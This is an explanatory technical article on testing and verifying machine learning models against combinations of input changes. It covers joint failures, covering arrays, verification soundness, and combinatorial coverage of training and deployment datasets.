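# Testing and verifying machine learning models against combinations of inputs

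## What it means for a model to fail on a combination of inputs

A model that answers questions about photographs may answer correctly when only the photograph is blurred or only the question is mistyped, but incorrectly when both are. Testing and verifying machine learning models against combinations of inputs means finding such failures, estimating how common they are and, where possible, proving mathematically that a range of inputs contains none. This work draws on combinatorial testing, which software engineers developed for programs with many settings, and on formal verification, which uses proofs to establish properties of a program.

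Wan and Wang (2026) recorded real cases of this failure in *M³-Test*. In one, they asked Qwen2.5-VL, an openly available model that takes images and text, a question about a photograph. The correct answer was "black". The model still answered "black" when they blurred the photograph slightly, and when they instead added errors to the question that text-scanning software makes, such as a 3 for an e. When they made both changes, it answered "brown".

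A *factor* is one respect in which an input can vary, such as blur, lighting or the wording of a question. A *level* is one of the values a factor can take in a test, and level 0 usually means no change. A *configuration* is one choice of level for every factor, which defines one test condition. Blur varies continuously, so a tester has to choose a few levels and assume that the model behaves predictably between them. Wan and Wang used blur radii of 1, 2, 4 and 6. A higher level does not always include the changes made at lower levels. Wan and Wang generated new typing errors at each level, so the errors at level 4 can fall on different words from those at level 3, and a model can pass at level 4 but fail at level 3.

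A *joint failure* occurs when a model is right on the clean input and on each change alone, but wrong when the changes are combined. Checking for one with two changes takes four runs: clean, first change only, second change only, and both. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) treats the four runs as a single test, because a raw count of errors under double changes includes errors that one of the changes, such as a blur or a typing mistake, would have caused by itself.

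Most research on unreliable models has concerned a narrower problem, the adversarial example, which is an input that someone has altered very slightly, usually by a tiny amount per pixel, so that the model misclassifies it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the usual formula for a model with no such weakness around an input c: for every x with ‖x − c‖ ≤ ε, the model assigns x the same class as c. This formula covers one kind of change, with a single limit ε on its size. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) widened the range of changes by introducing 75 common corruptions of photographs. But Arif, Botoeva and Hartung point out in *TestifAI* (2026) that benchmarks of this type treat each corruption as an indivisible unit, and a lane-detection model may handle fog and motion blur separately but fail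 when they occur together.

### Joint failure without interaction

A model can fail on two changes together even if the changes don't interact inside the model. Suppose its score for the right answer is 1.5 − a − b, where a is the strength of the blur and b the strength of the typing errors, each between 0 and 1, and it answers correctly only when the score is positive. The clean input scores 1.5. Either change alone, at full strength, lowers the score to 0.5, so every single-change test passes. Both at full strength lower it to −0.5, and the model gives a wrong answer.

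The formula has no interaction term for a and b, so full blur lowers the model's margin by one point whether or not the question contains errors. The margin starts at 1.5 points. Each change reduces it, and together they bring it below zero.

*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of an ordinary program that reaches a faulty line only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. Low pressure alone does not bring the program any closer to a wrong output. Here the factors do interact, and no single-change test gives any warning. In the toy model, by contrast, anyone who can read the score can see a warning, because each change alone lowers it from 1.5 to 0.5.

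Duan and colleagues turned this difference into a measurement. For each joint failure they took the model's margin, meaning the log-probability (or the equivalent raw score) of the best correct answer minus that of the wrong answer the model ended up giving. They then predicted the margin under both changes by simple addition:

predicted margin = margin with image change + margin with text change − clean margin

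For the toy model, the prediction is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.5 = −0.5, which matches the actual result. Duan and colleagues class a failure as additive if the prediction is zero or less, because the two separate effects are then enough to account for it. If the prediction is positive and the model fails anyway, they class the failure as an interaction. Of 84,768 joint failures that they could classify, 83.5% were additive. The typical pair of changes did slightly less damage together than the sum predicted.

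The toy model fairly describes most of the findings. But the figure comes from older models that specialists had tuned for single tasks, and from the particular edits that the VLTest software generates. It also depends on the scale used to measure effects, since effects that add up in log-probabilities multiply in odds.

### What independence would predict

When a tester can see only whether each answer is right or wrong, they need some other expectation to compare the combined result with. Testers usually assume that the changes act independently. Arif and colleagues give an example in which three changes, applied separately, leave a model with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If the changes act independently, accuracy under all three should be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504.

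They also describe how to check the assumption cheaply. Run the tests with two changes, compare each result with the product of the two single accuracies, and divide the gap by the sampling error. For the first two changes the product is 0.72. On 1,000 test inputs the standard error of that figure is about 0.014, so a measured accuracy of 0.76 would sit nearly three standard errors away, too far to put down to luck. Squaring such gaps and adding them over all the configurations gives a standard chi-squared test. (The plain product has a small flaw. If the model already errs on some clean inputs, it counts those errors once per factor. With a clean accuracy of 0.95, multiplying the shares of initially correct answers that survive each change gives a prediction of about 0.56.)

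A real model's accuracy under a combination can be higher or lower than the independence baseline, which is the product of its accuracies on the single tests. Accumulated damage lowers accuracy below that product. In the toy case, every input passes both single tests, so independence predicts perfect accuracy under the combination, but the true accuracy at full strength is zero.

When the same questions are hard under several changes, the share that the model answers correctly under every change is higher than the product of the separate accuracies. Suppose three changes, applied one at a time, make the model fail on 10, 20 and 30 of 100 questions. If the 10 are among the 20 and the 20 are among the 30, the model answers 70 questions correctly under every change. If no question fails under more than one change, that number is only 40. The separate accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70% in both cases,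 and their product, about 50%, lies between the two results.

Reliability theory has a tool for this, the difficulty function, which *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) takes from Littlewood and Miller's model of separately written programs. It gives, for each input x, the probability θ(x) that a randomly chosen program fails on x. The same idea works for changes. Let θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) be the probabilities that changes A and B break input x, and suppose that for any one input the two breakages really are independent. The share of inputs that both changes break is still

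mean(θ_A) × mean(θ_B) + covariance(θ_A, θ_B)

and the covariance is positive whenever the inputs that are hard under A tend to be hard under B.

Failures usually fall on the same inputs more often than they would if they were independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), an experiment on programs written by AI agents, independence predicted about 115 cases of programs failing together over a million inputs, but 429 occurred. *RAMP* (2024) reports an image classifier with 42.9%, 35.7% and 50.3% accuracy under three types of adversarial attack. Multiplying these figures gives under 8%, yet the classifier withstood all three attacks on 35.6% of the images, almost equal to its lowest accuracy. This example somewhat overstates the dependence, because the types of attack overlap and because an image the classifier gets wrong without any attack counts as a failure under all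 three. The attacks were also applied one at a time, so the figures show whether the same images are hard under different attacks and include no failures under combined attacks. Wan and Wang did test combinations, and the same questions again failed repeatedly. Among questions that had passed every single-change test, about five times as many failed under two or more combinations as would have if every question had the same risk of failing.

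The same questions may fail under different rewrites because the model only narrowly favored the right answer in the original wording. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six rewritten versions of each of 399 multiple-choice questions that the language model Qwen3-32B had answered correctly. They measured the "decision reserve", which is the gap between the scores of the right option and the highest-scoring wrong option on the original wording. This gap alone predicted which rewrites the model would get wrong with an AUROC of 0.869, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, on questions and types of rewriting that were not used to fit the predictor.

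In the toy model, this amounts to replacing 1.5 with a reserve that differs from question to question. At full strength, each change subtracts one point from the reserve. A question with a reserve of 1 or less fails under either change alone, and one with a reserve of more than 2 passes even under both. The joint failures are the questions with reserves above 1 and up to 2, which fail only when both changes are applied.

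Accuracies alone will not reveal how many such questions there are. Wan and Wang show this with four requests, all of which the model answers correctly when clean:

| Request | Image change only | Text change only | Both changes, model A | Both changes, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | wrong |
| 2 | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| 3 | wrong | right | right | right |
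| 4 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Every column has an accuracy of 50%, but Model A has no joint failure and Model B has one, on request 1, the only request that passed both single tests. To find joint failures, a tester has to keep the results for each request.

### How fast the configurations multiply

Testing every combination is possible only for small problems. Three factors with six levels each, including level 0 for no change, give 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 configurations. Arif and colleagues break these down into 1 with no factors changed, 15 with one changed, 75 with two and 125 with three.

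The order of the changes can also matter. Blurring a noisy image smooths the noise away, whereas adding noise to a blurred image leaves the noise sharp. Two changes have 2 possible orders and three have 6, so the count becomes 1 + 15 + 2 × 75 + 6 × 125 = 916.

The model must then run on every test input under each configuration. With 10,000 test images, the 216 unordered configurations take 2.16 million runs. A fourth factor raises the number of configurations to 1,296, and ten factors would give about 60 million, still ignoring order. One way to avoid testing every configuration is to use a covering array, a list of tests in which every combination of levels for any two factors (or any three, or any t) appears at least once.

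### When a wrong answer counts against the model

Kuhn and colleagues remark that generating a thousand tests is of little use if nobody can say what the output should be for each. Software testers call this the oracle problem. For an unaltered test image, a human label provides the correct output. For an altered one, testers mostly rely on a *metamorphic relation*, a rule stating how a change to the input should affect the output. The most common rule is that the output should stay the same. For example, a model that correctly labels a photograph of a dog should give the same label when the photograph is made slightly darker.

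The rule is reliable only if the changes preserve the input's meaning. To avoid altering meaning, Wan and Wang never edited negations, quantity words, anything containing a digit or any word shorter than four characters. Two annotators then read 300 edited questions and found the meaning intact in every one.

Automatic generators do worse. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines a valid input as one to which a person can confidently assign a label from the task. Automated checks passed 84% of the images from the five generators it examined as valid, but some valid images no longer had the label of the image they came from. For example, if an image generated from a 3 now looks like an 8, it is still a valid input, and a model that reads it as an 8 is correct.

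Combinations add a difficulty of their own, because two changes can each be harmless to the answer and together destroy it. Suppose the question is which team a footballer plays for, and the shirt shows both the club's colours and its crest. Turning the picture grey removes the colours and leaves the crest. Blur removes the crest and leaves the colours. With both changes no clue remains, a person could not answer either, and an error is no fault of the model. (One might still want the model to admit that it cannot tell, but that is a different test.)

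Duan and colleagues measured a related problem, using a second AI model to judge whether each altered input kept its original answer. In 8.3% of the cases where a model's output under both changes no longer matched the reference answer, each change alone had preserved the right answer but the two together had changed it. Checking each change separately would miss these cases. Wan and Wang's tests could have the same problem, because their annotators judged the edited wording of 300 questions but not each pairing of an edited question with a damaged photograph.

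Discarding the most heavily altered inputs would be a crude remedy. Arif and colleagues compared two versions of one image whose levels of alteration added up to the same total. The version with four changes remained plausibly recognisable, while the version with three probably did not. They also tried filtering images by a standard measure of realism, but found that images with equal scores could differ in whether they were identifiable. Somebody still has to decide which combinations belong to the model's *operating envelope*, the range of conditions and combinations of conditions in which it is meant to work.

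### Tests, proofs and statistical bounds

A passing test shows that the model was right on the inputs tested. A proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once, but it needs an exact statement to prove, called a *specification*. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines a specification as a condition that selects inputs, paired with a condition that the outputs for those inputs must meet. A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove that a model meets a specification or to find an input that violates it.

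A specification for the toy model might require the score to be positive whenever a and b are both between 0 and 0.7. The score falls as either strength rises, so its lowest value in this range is 0.1, at a = b = 0.7. This proves that the specification holds for every pair of strengths in the range, including untested ones. If the range is extended to 1, the specification no longer holds, and a = b = 1 is a counterexample.

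*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) also allows a verifier to return "unknown", instead of "true" or "false", if it can't decide. The paper defines a verifier as *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved, and *complete* if, given enough time, it proves every true property.

Soundness and completeness are each of little use without the other. A program that always outputs "unknown" is sound, because it never makes a false claim. A program that searches for counterexamples and outputs "true" whenever it finds none is complete, as Szász and colleagues note, because it will find none when none exist. But it is not sound, because it can miss counterexamples that do exist. Treating a passing test suite as a proof is unsound for the same reason.

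Practical verifiers often keep soundness and give up completeness. Suppose the toy specification covers all strengths with a + b ≤ 1.4. The score never drops below 0.1 there, so the property is true. A verifier that tracks only the separate range of each factor also includes the case a = b = 1, so it computes a worst case of −0.5 and has to output "unknown".

A statistical bound also covers a whole range of inputs, but it limits how often failures occur, not where. If a and b are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the toy model fails one time in eight. Twenty random tests would still all pass about 7% of the time, so twenty passes are weak evidence. All 300 of Wan and Wang's edited questions stayed intact, which is stronger evidence. By Wilson's formula, which gives n/(n + 3.84) at 95% confidence when all n cases pass, at least 98.7% of such edits preserve the meaning.

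A *certificate* is either a proof that covers a stated set of inputs or a statistical bound on the failure rate over that set. A statistical bound holds only for the distribution the test inputs were sampled from. A tester who sampled strengths between 0 and 0.7 would never see the toy model fail, and could certify a failure rate close to zero even though the model always fails at full strength.

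## Testing every small combination of factors with covering arrays

One or two conditions are enough to trigger most failures of ordinary software. A microwave oven's control program might crash when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes, whatever the other settings are. If most faults are like this, a tester who tries every pair of settings will find most of them without trying every combination of all the settings.

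Researchers at NIST began checking in 1999 whether most faults really do depend on only a few factors. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, examined 329 error reports from a large NASA data-management system and compared the results with earlier counts for recalled medical devices, the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server. The NIST guide by Kuhn and colleagues adds network security software and TCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The table gives the percentage of failures triggered by no more than the stated number of factors.

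| System | 1 factor | 2 factors | 3 factors | 4 factors | 5 factors | 6 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| TCAS | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

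By 2023 the list had grown to ten systems. Kuhn (2023) reports in *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods* that none of them had a failure that needed more than six factors to trigger it.

The counts in the table are rough. The medical figures rest on 109 of 342 recalls, because the other records had too little detail. In the browser and server reports, researchers often couldn't tell whether a condition was necessary and counted it as necessary when in doubt, so some of the high counts may be too high. Researchers planted the TCAS errors. Bug reports are also biased toward failures that need few conditions, because somebody has to run into a bug to report it. A failure that needs eight rare conditions could sit in a program for years without being reported.

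Kuhn and colleagues suggest that the pattern arises because a faulty line can cause a failure only when the program reaches it, and programs reach most lines through simple conditions. Among 7,685 "if" and "while" conditions in aircraft software, 74% involved a single variable, 94% at most two and 98% at most three.

### What a covering array contains

Written as a table, a t-way covering array has one test in each row and one factor in each column, and any t columns contain every combination of their levels. The smallest interesting case, which Lei, Kacker and colleagues, in *IPOG*, use as their first example, has three factors that are each off (0) or on (1), and t = 2:

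| Test | Blur | Typing errors | Dim lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Any two of these columns contain 00, 01, 10 and 11, so four tests cover every pair of values, where exhaustive testing takes eight. The row 111 is missing, so the tests will not detect a failure that needs all three changes. The single-change rows 001, 010 and 100 are also missing. If test B fails, the typing errors or the lighting alone may be the cause, so a tester who wants to count joint failures has to add the single-change tests.

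Each entry in the third column is the remainder when the sum of the first two levels is divided by the number of levels. The same rule works for three factors with six levels each. The first two columns run through their 36 combinations, the rule fills in the third, and the resulting 36 tests cover every pair, whereas testing every configuration would take 216. No shorter list could cover every pair, because two six-level factors have 36 combinations and each row contains only one of them. In general, covering every combination of t factors with v levels each takes at least v^t rows.

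Adding factors requires few extra tests, because each test covers one combination for every group of t factors. With 20 factors, a single test covers 4,845 four-way combinations. For on-off factors and t = 2, the exact minimum number of tests is known. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest number of factors that N tests can cover as the binomial coefficient C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉). Four tests are enough for 3 factors, six for 10, eight for 35 and ten for 126.

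Three-way arrays are longer than two-way arrays, but their length grows just as slowly as factors are added. Kuhn and colleagues show that 13 tests cover every three-way combination of ten on-off factors, compared with 1,024 tests for exhaustive testing, and 34 factors need only 33 tests. For n factors with v levels each, the length of a t-way array is roughly proportional to v^t × log n, so raising t by one multiplies the number of tests by about v. Random tests also cover most combinations quickly, but they are slow to reach the last few. For ten factors with four levels each, 151 well-chosen tests cover every three-way combination, while random selection needs more than 900.

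### Building an array one factor at a time

The remainder rule works only for some numbers of factors, and most testing tools build arrays by search instead. IPOG, an algorithm introduced by Lei and colleagues, starts with every combination of levels of the first t factors and then adds the other factors one by one. For each new factor, it first extends every existing row with the level that covers the most missing combinations, a step called horizontal growth. It then adds rows to cover any combinations still missing, which is called vertical growth.

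An example in NIST's *Pairwise Testing and Beyond* has two factors with two levels and one with three. Call them blur (off or on), typing errors (off or on) and lighting (normal, dim or bright). IPOG builds this pairwise array:

| Test | Blur | Typing errors | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | normal |
| 2 | off | on | dim |
| 3 | on | off | bright |
| 4 | on | on | normal |
| 5 | on | off | dim |
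| 6 | off | on | bright |

The first two columns of tests 1 to 4 are the starting combinations. Test 1 gets normal lighting. Test 2 gets dim lighting because it adds two new pairs, whereas normal lighting would add only one, since test 1 already combines it with no blur. Tests 3 and 4 get their lighting in the same way.

Four pairs are then missing. IPOG starts a fifth row to combine blur with dim lighting, and leaves typing errors blank. It then fills the blank with "no typing errors", which covers another missing pair, no typing errors with dim lighting. A sixth row covers the remaining two pairs in the same way. Six tests is the minimum here because typing errors and lighting have six combinations, and each test covers only one of them.

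Choosing the best level row by row doesn't always give the shortest list of tests. In Lei and colleagues' three-way example, with three on-off factors and one three-level factor, IPOG produces 14 tests, but 12 are enough. One 12-test solution pairs the first level of the three-level factor with the on-off settings 000, 011, 101 and 110, the second level with 111, 100, 010 and 001, and the third level with either of those two sets.

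Building a covering array can be slow. *Better Safe Than Sorry! Automated Identification of Functionality-Breaking Security-Configuration Rules* (2023) reports timings for a real set of Windows 10 security settings. IPOG took 0.7 seconds to build 20 tests covering all pairs, about six minutes to build 70 covering all triples, and about 50 hours to build 209 covering all four-way combinations. This matters less when testing image models, because an array depends only on the factors and levels, so the same one can be reused for every model and image.

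### Combinations that cannot occur

Some combinations make no sense, such as a photograph taken at midnight in direct sunlight. Deleting the rows that contain them from a finished array is a bad remedy, because those rows also contain possible combinations. Tsuchiya (2019), in *Using binary decision diagrams for constraint handling in combinatorial interaction testing*, gives the example of a printer with three paper sizes, three feed trays and three paper types, where nine tests cover every pair of settings. B4 paper must go through the bypass tray, and the bypass tray doesn't take thick paper. All three tests with B4 paper break one of these rules, so deleting them would leave no test that prints on B4.

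The two rules together also forbid thick B4 paper, although that pair appears in neither rule. To detect this, a program has to check whether it can complete a partly filled row without breaking any rule. The version of IPOG that handles constraints runs this check on every combination before trying to cover it, and again whenever it extends a row. Tsuchiya notes that these checks often take most of the running time. In the printer example, the result has ten tests, one more than without the rules, even though there are fewer pairs to cover. Serra and colleagues note that finding the shortest pairwise array becomes NP-hard once rules forbid some pairs, so no known method is fast on all large cases.

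Deciding which combinations to exclude is harder for altered photographs and questions, because the factors alone don't determine whether a question can be answered. In the earlier footballer example, grey and blur together made the question about the team unanswerable, but a question about the number of players might still be easy. A rule against combining grey with blur would discard both questions, so the tester has to judge each input separately.

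### From a failing test to the combination responsible

A failing test with 20 factors contains 4,845 four-way combinations, and perhaps only one of them causes the failure. The basic way to find the cause is to list the combinations that appear in failing tests and cross out those that also appear in a passing test.

Suppose that in the six-test array above, only test 5 fails (blur, no typing errors, dim lighting). Blur without typing errors also appears in test 3, which passed. That leaves two pairs that could have caused the failure: blur with dim lighting, and dim lighting with no typing errors. A seventh test with blur, typing errors and dim lighting contains only the first pair. If a pair caused the failure, this test's result shows which one.

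Kuhn and colleagues add further rules. If every test in a t-way array passes, any remaining failure must depend on more than t factors. A combination that causes a failure must also appear in the failing tests of any stronger array. These rules eliminate some candidates but often leave several, especially with continuous factors. If a program fails whenever x is above 100, y is 3 and z is below 1,000, the analysis can return hundreds of combinations of specific values, all caused by one faulty branch.

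*Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* describes another approach, which starts from one case that works and one that fails. It treats the failing case as the working case plus a list of changes, and tests cases with only some of those changes to find which ones cause the failure. This fits altered images and questions well because the clean input can serve as the working case. If an input with eight changes fails, the tester can remove some of them and run it again.

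### What the guarantee requires

For any t factors, a t-way covering array includes every combination of their levels in at least one test. If one of these combinations makes the system fail whatever the other factors are, at least one test is therefore guaranteed to fail.

A pairwise array is certain to expose a two-factor fault only if that pair of values causes a failure every time it appears. Kuhn and colleagues give a small program that returns early if a and b are both true, and otherwise reaches a faulty line if c and d are both true. A pairwise array must include a test with c and d true, but it can miss the fault because a and b may also be true in that test, making the program return early. The failure requires three conditions: c is true, d is true, and at least one of a and b is false. A three-way array is therefore certain to trigger it.

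NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes testing all t-way combinations as "in some sense equivalent to exhaustive testing" if all failures involve t or fewer factors. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo concede that nobody can know the right t in advance. They suggest using the failure history of similar systems and testing one level higher, so if no failure has involved more than four factors, the tester tests all five-way combinations. They also limit the claim of equivalence to software whose factors have few distinct values and whose behavior doesn't depend on complicated sequences of events.

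There is good evidence that test suites covering more combinations find more faults in ordinary programs. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, compared 295,624 test suites on eight open-source projects, including the text-search tool grep and the compression tool gzip. They measured the share of possible t-way combinations each suite contained, which a tester can calculate without running the program, and the share of known faults it detected. The share of combinations covered was a valid predictor of the share of faults detected.

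That score can't distinguish between two pairwise arrays, since both contain 100% of the pairs. Qin and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to compare how many triples each array contains. The four-test array for blur, typing errors and dim lighting contains half of the eight possible triples, so it has a 50% chance of catching a failure that needs one particular triple, if all eight are equally likely to cause it. But all of this evidence comes from programs with branches.

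### Where learned models differ

Kuhn lists as an open research question whether failures of autonomous systems also depend on only a few factors. There is reason to doubt that they do, because a neural network runs the same code on every input. Its behavior depends on its weights, and it has no simple branches that would keep the number of factors low.

Failures follow a different pattern when the damage from each change adds up. Suppose that each of ten changes takes half a point off a model's score for the right answer, and that the model is right while the score stays positive. The model then fails under any two changes if its score starts at 0.7, but only under five or more if it starts at 2.2. The number of factors in a failure therefore depends on the model's score on the original question, and it can exceed six. Duan and colleagues' finding that most joint failures were additive suggests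 that this case is common, at least in older, specialized models.

A covering array can still find such failures. Take the question that starts at 2.2 and the 13-test array for ten on-off factors. The array isn't guaranteed to find five-way failures in general, but it must find one here. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten changes, and for each of them the array must include a test with all three switched on. A test with four or fewer changes covers at most four of these triples, so 13 such tests would cover at most 52. At least one test must therefore apply five or more changes, and the model fails that test.

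Finding the combination responsible is less useful here because any of 252 sets of five changes is enough to cause the failure, so there is no single fault to repair. Pairwise arrays can also leave out the most damaging configuration, as the four-test array leaves out 111. A tester who suspects that damage accumulates can add a row with every change applied, provided a person could still answer the resulting question.

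A program either fails on a configuration or doesn't, but a model under blur and dim lighting fails on some photographs and not on others. The covering array's guarantee therefore holds for one photograph and one question at a time, and to use it the tester has to run the whole array on each pair. With 10,000 images and 36 configurations, that is 360,000 runs.

Using a different image for each configuration takes far fewer test runs but gives up the guarantee. If a combination makes the model fail on 5% of images and the array tests it on one random image, the test has a 5% chance of revealing the failure. The tester would need 59 images for a 95% chance of seeing it. Elimination also fails if the tester pools results from different images, because a pass on an easy image would rule out a combination that causes failures on a hard one. Randomness in the model's answers, or in how the typing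 errors are generated, can also lead the tester to rule out the true cause.

**Continuous factors.** Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo repeat the usual advice to divide a continuous factor into classes within which the program presumably behaves alike. A tester can find the boundary in the code if a program checks whether pressure is below 10, but a model's boundary for one factor can depend on the values of the others. In the earlier toy model, with a score of 1.5 − a − b, failure begins at b = 0.8 when a is 0.7, and at b = 0.5 when a is 1. A tester who chose the levels 0 and 0.7 for both factors would cover every pair and see no failure. More levels would help, but a pairwise array with ten levels per factor needs at least 100 tests, and a three-way array at least 1,000.

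Some researchers have looked for better factors inside the model. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes DeepCT, which tries to cover combinations of neuron activity. However, Wan and Wang point to evidence that activating more neurons doesn't reliably expose more defects. The survey also describes a method that uses a latent space, the compressed numerical description from which a generative model produces images. The method divides this space into regions that hold equal shares of the data and combines them using a covering array. This gives a principled way to choose levels, but a region may not correspond to anything a tester would recognize, such as fog.

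Wan and Wang also show that what counts as "every pair" depends on how the tester divides the changes into factors. Suppose there are four kinds of image damage and four kinds of text damage, each at four strengths. If the tester uses two factors, image damage and text damage, each has 16 levels (one for each kind at each strength), and covering every pair takes all 256 combinations. Treating kind and strength as separate factors gives four factors with four levels each, and 16 tests are then enough to cover every pair.

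Both lists are pairwise arrays, but they guarantee different things. Suppose the model fails only when strong blur occurs with mild misspelling. In the first list that is a pair, so the array must contain it. In the second it is a four-way combination, and the array contains only 16 of the 256. For this reason, Wan and Wang judge a shortened test suite by how many of the known failures on individual requests it finds, and count the failures it misses among the requests that pass. Arif and colleagues similarly caution that covering arrays ensure variety among the tests but don't predict how a model will behave under larger combinations that nobody has run.

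## Measuring which combinations a dataset or test suite contains

A covering array specifies which tests to create. Most image datasets are instead collected from available photographs, without planning which combinations will appear. A tester can still list the possible combinations and count how many the dataset contains.

Take four photographs, with the animal, the background and the light as factors:

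| Photograph | Animal | Background | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | husky | city | day |
| 2 | husky | city | dusk |
| 3 | wolf | snow | day |
| 4 | wolf | snow | dusk |

*Combinatorial coverage* is the share of possible t-way combinations that a dataset contains. Three factors with two levels each have 12 possible pairs of levels. The photographs contain all four pairs of animal and light and all four of background and light, but only two of the four pairs of animal and background. Their pairwise coverage is therefore 10/12, or 83%. They contain four of the eight triples, so their three-way coverage is 50%.

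Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, write this as

CCₜ(D) = |Dₜ| / |Uₜ|

where Dₜ is the set of t-way combinations in the dataset D, and Uₜ is the set of all valid ones. Combinations that cannot occur don't count.

The two missing pairs are a husky in snow and a wolf in a city. A model that answers "wolf" when it detects snow and "husky" otherwise would label all four photographs correctly. Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024), in slides with the same title as the paper by Cody and colleagues, describe a classifier that had learned to do this. LIME, a tool that highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a model's answer, highlighted the snow. Finding out why the model relied on snow required looking at the training data, which contained no huskies in snow. A test set with the same gap would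 not have exposed the problem, because the model would have labeled those images correctly too.

The 83% coverage figure can be misleading, because the dataset lacks the only two pairs that could have taught the model to look at the animal. Reporting coverage separately for each pair of factors helps show this gap, and here gives 100%, 100% and 50%. Another option is to count only combinations that include the label, here the animal, since the model has to predict it. The photographs contain six of those eight pairs, or 75%.

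Full pairwise coverage can still leave out important three-way combinations. In *Assured Autonomy*, Kuhn quotes an account in which a car's sensors missed street signs, lane markings and pedestrians because of the rain, the direction of the sun and a shift in the car's angle, a combination of at least three factors.

### Comparing training data with deployment data

Many possible combinations never come up where a model is used, so low coverage of all of them may not matter. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed comparing two datasets with each other instead. *Set difference combinatorial coverage* is the share of combinations in the deployment data that are absent from the training data:

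SDCCₜ(deployment, training) = |deploymentₜ \ trainingₜ| / |deploymentₜ|

The backslash means "in the first set but not in the second". A value of 0 means the training data contain every combination found in deployment, and a value of 1 means they contain none of them.

Suppose a model trained on the four photographs is used only on huskies in snow, by day and at dusk. The new photographs contain five pairs, and only husky with snow is absent from the training data, so the set difference is 1/5, or 20%. But that pair appears in every new photograph, and the snow rule misclassifies them all. A tester should therefore count the affected images as well as the missing combinations. Reversing the two datasets changes the set difference to 60%, because six of the ten training pairs are absent from the new photographs.

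Lanus and colleagues illustrated the measure with a model that decides whether a satellite image contains a plane. Ahamed, Aggarwal and colleagues (2021), in *ATTL*, give the details. The researchers used 21,151 images from Southern California and 10,849 from Northern California. The images came with almost no descriptive data, so the researchers computed twelve factors from the pixels: the mean and variance of red, green, blue, hue, saturation and luminance. They divided each factor into three ranges of equal width. Pairing each of the 36 ranges with each of the two labels, plane and no plane, gives 72 pairs.

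The southern images contained 60 of the pairs and the northern images 67, even though the northern set was about half the size. Eight of the 67 northern pairs (12%) were absent from the southern set, but only one of the 60 southern pairs (2%) was absent from the northern set. A model trained on southern images was 98% accurate on southern images and 92.19% accurate on northern ones. A model trained on northern images showed no such drop on southern images. Kuhn, Raunak, Kacker and colleagues (2024) argue in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* that the set difference could have predicted this result, which seems surprising if one expects the larger dataset to be better for training.

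This is weak evidence for a prediction method. It comes from predicting which direction would be worse for a single pair of datasets, and a random guess would be right half the time.

Cody and colleagues ran a larger experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a classifier on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on 10,000 images at each of six angles of rotation. They used four factors:

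- the digit itself
- whether the digit contains a closed loop (0, 6, 8 and 9)
- the average pixel value, in four bins
- the image's region in the compressed space of an autoencoder, a network that reduces an image to a few numbers and then rebuilds it

They reduced the autoencoder's space to two dimensions and cut it into 25 equal squares to get the regions. The table gives their results for pairs as percentages. A "new pair" is one that the upright digits don't contain.

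| Rotation | Accuracy | Training pairs absent from rotated images | Rotated-image pairs absent from training | Accuracy on images with no new pair | Accuracy on images with a new pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95 | 4 | 7 | 96 | 81 |
| 30° | 75 | 6 | 5 | 76 | 51 |
| 45° | 44 | 9 | 10 | 49 | 18 |
| 60° | 27 | 15 | 7 | 31 | 10 |
| 75° | 20 | 25 | 7 | 24 | 9 |
| 90° | 17 | 28 | 9 | 21 | 9 |

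The last two columns support the method, because at every angle the classifier did much worse on images containing a pair absent from the training data. The combination mattered and not just the region, as shown when Cody and colleagues instead counted every image from a region with at least one new pair. The difference at 45° then shrank to 55% against 39%, and at 90° it reversed.

The evidence for the overall score is weaker. On the digits, accuracy fell steadily as the share of training pairs absent from the rotated images rose. But the share of rotated-image pairs absent from training, which is the natural measure of how unfamiliar the new data are, stayed between 5% and 10% while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. In the plane study, the second measure was the useful one, and anyone using the first would have wrongly predicted a drop for the model trained on northern images.

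Coverage is also of little use for inputs whose important features are missing from the list of factors. When the images were rotated 90°, 6,848 of the 10,000 contained only familiar pairs, and the classifier still got 79% of those wrong. Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error when they left out the autoencoder region, because rotation hardly affects loops or average pixel values.

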